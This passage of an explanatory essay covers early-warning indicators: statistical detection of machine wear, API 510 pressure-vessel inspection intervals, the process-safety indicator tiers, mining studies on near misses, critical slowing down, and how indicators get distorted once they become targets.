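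Using every monthly reading is quicker. If the owner knows that the machine started with no wear, they can fit a line through the origin, and its slope estimates the monthly rate of wear. After n readings, the standard error of the slope is

5 / √(1² + 2² + … + n²).

After six months, two standard errors come to 1.05 points, just above the true difference of 1.02. After seven months they come to 0.85, so the extra wear is detectable well before the machine fails in month 37.

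| Method | Month when the expected gap reaches two standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One reading | 10 |
| Line through the origin, monthly readings | 7 |
| Line with an unknown starting value | 11 |
| One reading each from this machine and a comparison machine | 14 |
| Lines through the origin for both machines | 8 |
| Output | No warning before failure |

Random error will delay the alarm beyond these dates about half the time. For a 90 per cent chance of an alarm, the owner needs about 16 months with one reading, or about 9 months with the line through the origin. A sound machine has about a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check, so an owner with 200 machines should expect four or five false alarms in each round of checks.

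The line through the origin depends on an accurate meter. If the meter always understates wear by 5 points, the line after seven months gives a rate of 1.68 per cent a month, which looks very close to normal. Estimating the starting value as well as the rate removes this error, but delays the result until month 11.

A comparison machine helps if the owner doesn't know the normal rate of wear, but its readings add noise. The times in the table also assume that the two machines would wear equally at the same speed. If wear rates vary by 20 per cent between machines of the same type, the expected gap for one pair never exceeds about 1.6 standard deviations, however long the owner measures. Four machines at each speed would double that limit to 3.2.

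### How often to inspect a pressure vessel

Direct inspection usually gives the clearest answer, but it may mean stopping the plant, so owners need a rule for how often to do it. For pressure vessels in refineries and chemical plants, a common rule comes from API 510, the American Petroleum Institute's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Code*. Under the 2006 edition, inspectors measure the wall at marked places and calculate

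remaining life = (measured thickness − required thickness) / corrosion rate.

They must inspect the vessel again within half its remaining life or ten years, whichever is shorter.

Suppose a wall must be at least 12 mm thick. It was 20 mm when new and 18 mm after ten years, so it has lost 0.2 mm a year and has 30 years left. Half of that is 15 years, so the ten-year maximum applies. In year 20 the wall measures 14 mm. It has lost an average of 0.3 mm a year since it was new, but 0.4 mm a year since the last inspection. Inspectors have to compare the two rates and choose the one that better reflects current conditions. At 0.4 mm a year the wall has five years left, and the next inspection is due within two and a half years.

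Setting the inspection interval at half the remaining life allows for some error in the estimated corrosion rate. If the rate doubles the day after an inspection, the wall thins to its minimum required thickness just as the next inspection falls due. The rule doesn't protect against a much larger error, like the one the nuclear industry made about corrosion at Davis-Besse.

When a vessel has less than four years left, the inspection interval may be its whole remaining life, up to two years. Without such an exception, the intervals would keep halving indefinitely. But a vessel with two years left may run for the full two years with no allowance for faster corrosion. It still has some protection, because the required thickness is greater than the thickness at which the wall would burst.

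Owners can exceed the usual limits if a risk assessment justifies it. Later wording, quoted in SAFTENG's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Frequencies*, also removes the requirement for an internal inspection at half the remaining life if staff can monitor the thinning from outside, and sets a separate maximum time between thickness measurements.

Alvarado (2015), in *Effective End of Useful Life Strategies for Pressure Equipment*, warns that straight-line forecasts of wear are often inaccurate, and that feeds and operating practices change even when the model is good. The code requires new intervals when service conditions change, but its examples are changes in the contents and in the operating pressure or temperature limits. An operator who pushes the same fluid through faster, within the old limits, might therefore not think to shorten the interval.

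Thickness readings can also miss local damage. If inspectors measure 20 spots that each cover a thousandth of the wall, they have a 2 per cent chance of finding a single randomly located pit. They improve the odds by measuring where they expect corrosion. An ultrasonic gauge may also show twice the true thickness on thin metal, so a dangerously thin wall can look sound.

The half-life rule is better at preventing failure than at preventing waste. If the owner expects a machine to last 60 months, the rule would put the first inspection in month 30. By then, the machine running 10 per cent too fast would have lost about 80 per cent of its life. The owner would avoid a surprise breakdown, but most of the extra wear would already have happened.

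### The four tiers of process-safety indicators

Some indicators count events instead of measuring equipment. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, investigators recommended common measures of *process safety*, which concerns fires, explosions and releases of dangerous materials. Personal safety concerns injuries such as cuts and falls, which can be rare at a refinery even while its pressure vessels corrode. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, notes that companies had confused the two, as became clear after Texas City and the accidents at Grangemouth in Scotland in 2000.

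API's *Recommended Practice 754*, last revised in 2021, sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Example | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major events | A large release of flammable gas | Public reporting |
| 2 | Less severe events | A smaller release | Public reporting |
| 3 | Near misses and challenges to safety systems | A relief valve opens to prevent excess pressure | Within the plant |
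| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | Inspections are overdue | Within the plant |

Tier 1 is the most lagging and Tier 4 the most leading. Keim testified for API that companies must use all four tiers but have more freedom in defining Tiers 3 and 4, because plants need different safeguards. This freedom makes Tiers 3 and 4 more useful to each plant but harder to compare between plants.

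Even the event counts in the upper tiers can change without any change in safety. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from the safety centre of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes definitions introduced in 2021 that moved outdoor releases of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to the lowest category of Tier 2, and removed releases of moderate ones from Tier 2. The definitions changed because corrosive materials had tended to do less harm than toxic or flammable ones. CCPS acknowledges that this may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount released. A company that compares its 2020 and 2022 totals should first recount the earlier events under the new definitions.

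### Do small events predict serious ones?

Azizi (2016) suggests in *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* that a rise in minor events might mean a serious one is imminent. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied about 50,000 workplace incidents and in the 1930s proposed a ratio of 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries to each major injury. Nobody can check the ratio, because his original data are not available.

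Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the triangle on 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. They calculated how much each extra incident at a mine in one year multiplied the odds of a fatal event there the next year.

| Extra incident | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
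| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Both values of 1.01 could easily be due to chance. Much of the apparent warning in the middle column probably reflects mine size, since mines with more working hours tend to have more incidents of every kind, including fatal ones.

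Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, examined 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, so the two studies overlap. After allowing for hours worked, they found each extra near miss went with 3 per cent higher odds of a fatal event the next year, while disabling injuries no longer had a significant effect. The near-miss result is unlikely to be chance, but the effect is small. If a mine has a 0.2 per cent chance of a fatal event next year, ten extra near misses raise the estimate to about 0.27 per cent.

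Incidents can also predict later changes in the indicators. Mines reported 67 per cent more near misses in the year after a fatal event. More may have occurred, or staff may have become more willing to report them. If staff were only reporting more, a manager would be wrong to treat the increase as bad news. Yorio and colleagues also describe a study by Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet (2011) of 28 offshore oil and gas installations, which found that workers' views of safety predicted the next year's incidents and that the previous year's incidents predicted those views.

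The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. In 17 years of data, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues found no discernible association between TRIR and deaths, and found that recordable injuries occurred almost entirely at random (*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, 2020).

Random variation alone makes the rate a poor guide for most companies. A company that works a million hours a year at a true rate of 1 should expect five injuries, but could easily have anywhere from two to nine by chance. To detect a 10 per cent change between two periods, it would need about 800 injuries in each, which means 160 million hours of work per period. An article published by the American Society of Safety Professionals similarly puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of hours.

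The mining and TRIR results may both be right. The near misses in the mining data include roof falls, fires, gas ignitions and hoist failures that hurt nobody. These can share causes with fatal accidents, whereas the cuts and sprains that dominate TRIR may not. Neither result concerns refinery explosions, so the evidence here that Tier 3 events predict Tier 1 events is only indirect. The CCPS training workshop *Process Safety Metrics* teaches companies to test their own Tier 3 and 4 indicators for "leading value", which is sensible because a company can't assume that its indicators have any.

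### Critical slowing down

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. Let x be the system's distance from its normal level. It shrinks at rate λ while random shocks keep disturbing it:

dx/dt = −λx + shocks.

At certain thresholds λ reaches zero, and the system stops returning to normal. Before that, a fraction exp(−λΔt) of any disturbance remains after a time Δt, so

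next x = exp(−λΔt) × x + new shocks.

*Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) shows how to get a warning signal from an equation of this form. Multiplying both sides by x and averaging removes the new shocks, because they are unrelated to the present x. Dividing by the average of x² then gives the correlation between one reading and the next, the *lag-one autocorrelation*, which equals exp(−λΔt). *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) explains that a system that changes more slowly stays more like its own past. The variance also grows, in proportion to 1/λ, because each disturbance lasts longer and more of them overlap.

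If the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1 a day, the autocorrelation of daily readings rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance increases tenfold. An analyst could notice this without knowing where the threshold is. But if recovery slows by only about 30 per cent, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.50, and detecting that difference takes roughly 370 daily readings before the change and another 370 after it. *Early warning signals for critical transitions* (2011) notes that lack of data often prevents reliable calculation.

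Ecologists tested the method at Peter Lake in Michigan by gradually adding largemouth bass, a predator, and leaving a neighbouring lake alone. Warning signs appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before its food web finished changing. This is encouraging, but one undisturbed lake is too few to show how often the method gives false alarms.

These indicators can give false alarms. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) considers stable systems that collapse only because of an unlucky run of shocks. Just before the collapse, such a system moves unusually far from its normal level, which can raise its variance and autocorrelation even though its recovery has not slowed. A researcher who looks only at past collapses may therefore find the expected signs and wrongly conclude that a threshold was approaching.

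The signs can also be absent or reversed. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) tested a cloud-cover system and found no rising trend in autocorrelation before it tipped, while variance rose only for the cloud fraction. For two interacting species, *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013) shows mathematically that the autocorrelation of either species is generally a poor signal, though its variance still grows close to the threshold. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes systems that return to normal faster before they switch, so both statistics fall. Researchers disagree about switches caused purely by random shocks, according to *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression* (2015).

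Critical slowing down can't warn of steady wear that ends in a break, because nothing pulls a worn part back towards its earlier state. When an automatic controller holds a temperature steady, how fast it recovers from a disturbance depends partly on the controller's settings, so retuning the controller could create or hide the signal. The method might still be useful for equipment that is running out of capacity to correct disturbances. A heater close to full power, for example, may take longer to restore a reactor's temperature after cold feed arrives.

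### Prices, limits, smaller steps and revisions

A warning helps only if it changes what the optimiser does. The owner can penalise the damage, forbid certain settings, change the process more gradually or revise the score at set times.

A price works well when damage grows smoothly, because it lets the optimiser adapt to new conditions. If the machine's output doubles in value, its best rate rises from 0.946 to about 1.12. An optimiser that pays the right price for wear will move to the new rate without further instructions. A fixed limit of 0.946 would prevent this and cost the owner about 10 a month.

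Near a threshold, a limit on the rate is safer than a price on wear. Suppose the output has its original value, but the machine's casing bursts at any rate above 1.1. If the owner halves the price of wear by mistake, the optimiser will run the machine at 1.12 and destroy the casing. In the earlier example, which had no threshold, the same mistake cost only about 8 a month. A limit of 1.05 prevents the burst and costs nothing while the price is right, because the optimiser then chooses 0.946. The owner can therefore use a price for ordinary decisions and a limit in case the price is wrong, provided somebody knows roughly where the threshold is.

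Like the interlocks described earlier, a limit on remaining life does not slow wear before the machine reaches that limit, but a limit on the monthly rate of wear would.

Making changes in smaller steps reduces the damage done before anyone notices, even though the damage takes longer to detect. If the operator speeds the machine up by 2 per cent instead of 10, the extra wear is only 0.17 points a month, and detecting it with the line through the origin takes 22 months instead of 7. By then the machine has lost an extra 3.8 points of its life, about half of the 7.1 points it would lose before detection with the larger step. This advantage disappears if the operator adds another 2 per cent every few months without waiting for a clear result.

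Owners can put prices or limits only on damage they know about. Revising the score at regular intervals, one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, lets them add something they missed. The interval has to be long enough for the indicators to show a change and short enough to leave time to respond. A yearly review would suit the machine, because by month 12 its wear is more than five standard errors above normal and it still has 25 months to run. The careless battery trader in the Massachusetts simulation could wear out most of a battery in a year, so software like it would need more frequent reviews.

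### When an indicator becomes a target

Rewarding people for an indicator gives them a reason to change the reading as well as the condition it measures, and changing the reading is often easier. Suppose one plant has 40 near misses a year and its staff report 90 per cent of them, while another has 60 and its staff report half. The first plant reports 36 and the second 30. A bonus for the lower count would go to the second plant, which is more dangerous, and would give the first plant's managers a reason to discourage reports.

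Cooper, in *Safety Metrics*, recounts similar complaints about injury rates. Critics say that companies wrongly use these rates to reward managers, that the rates are easy to manipulate, and that under-reporting distorts them. These complaints are plausible, but they don't show how common the manipulation is.

Physical measurements leave room for choice too. API 510 lets inspectors record either the thinnest reading at a measuring point or an average of several. Suppose three readings are 9, 11 and 13 mm, the required thickness is 8 mm, and the wall loses 0.5 mm a year. The thinnest reading gives a remaining life of two years and requires an inspection within that time. The average gives a remaining life of six years and requires an inspection within three. A manager rewarded for avoiding shutdowns has a reason to prefer the average, but the thinnest spot could then spend a year below the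 required thickness before anyone checks it.

Optimisation software can make an indicator unreliable even when nobody is trying to deceive. Suppose ten settings cause equal wear, but a virtual sensor estimates the wear for each with independent errors that have a standard deviation of about 10 per cent. An optimiser that minimises estimated wear will choose the setting with the lowest estimate, which on average is about 15 per cent below the true value. With a hundred settings, the average underestimate grows to about 25 per cent, because a wider search is more likely to include a setting where the sensor's error is large.

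One protection is to keep some measurements out of the score and use them as checks. CCPS recommends indicators that people can audit and that are independent of pressure to achieve a specific outcome. API's division between public and internal tiers may help with independence, since a company has less reason to make figures look better if they stay inside the plant. The company loses that benefit if it ties bonuses to those figures.

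An auditor can compare staff's near-miss reports with the control system's automatic log of alarms and relief-valve openings. At the second plant, the log might contain 60 events, of which staff reported 30. The owner should find out why half the events went unreported before rewarding anyone for the low count.
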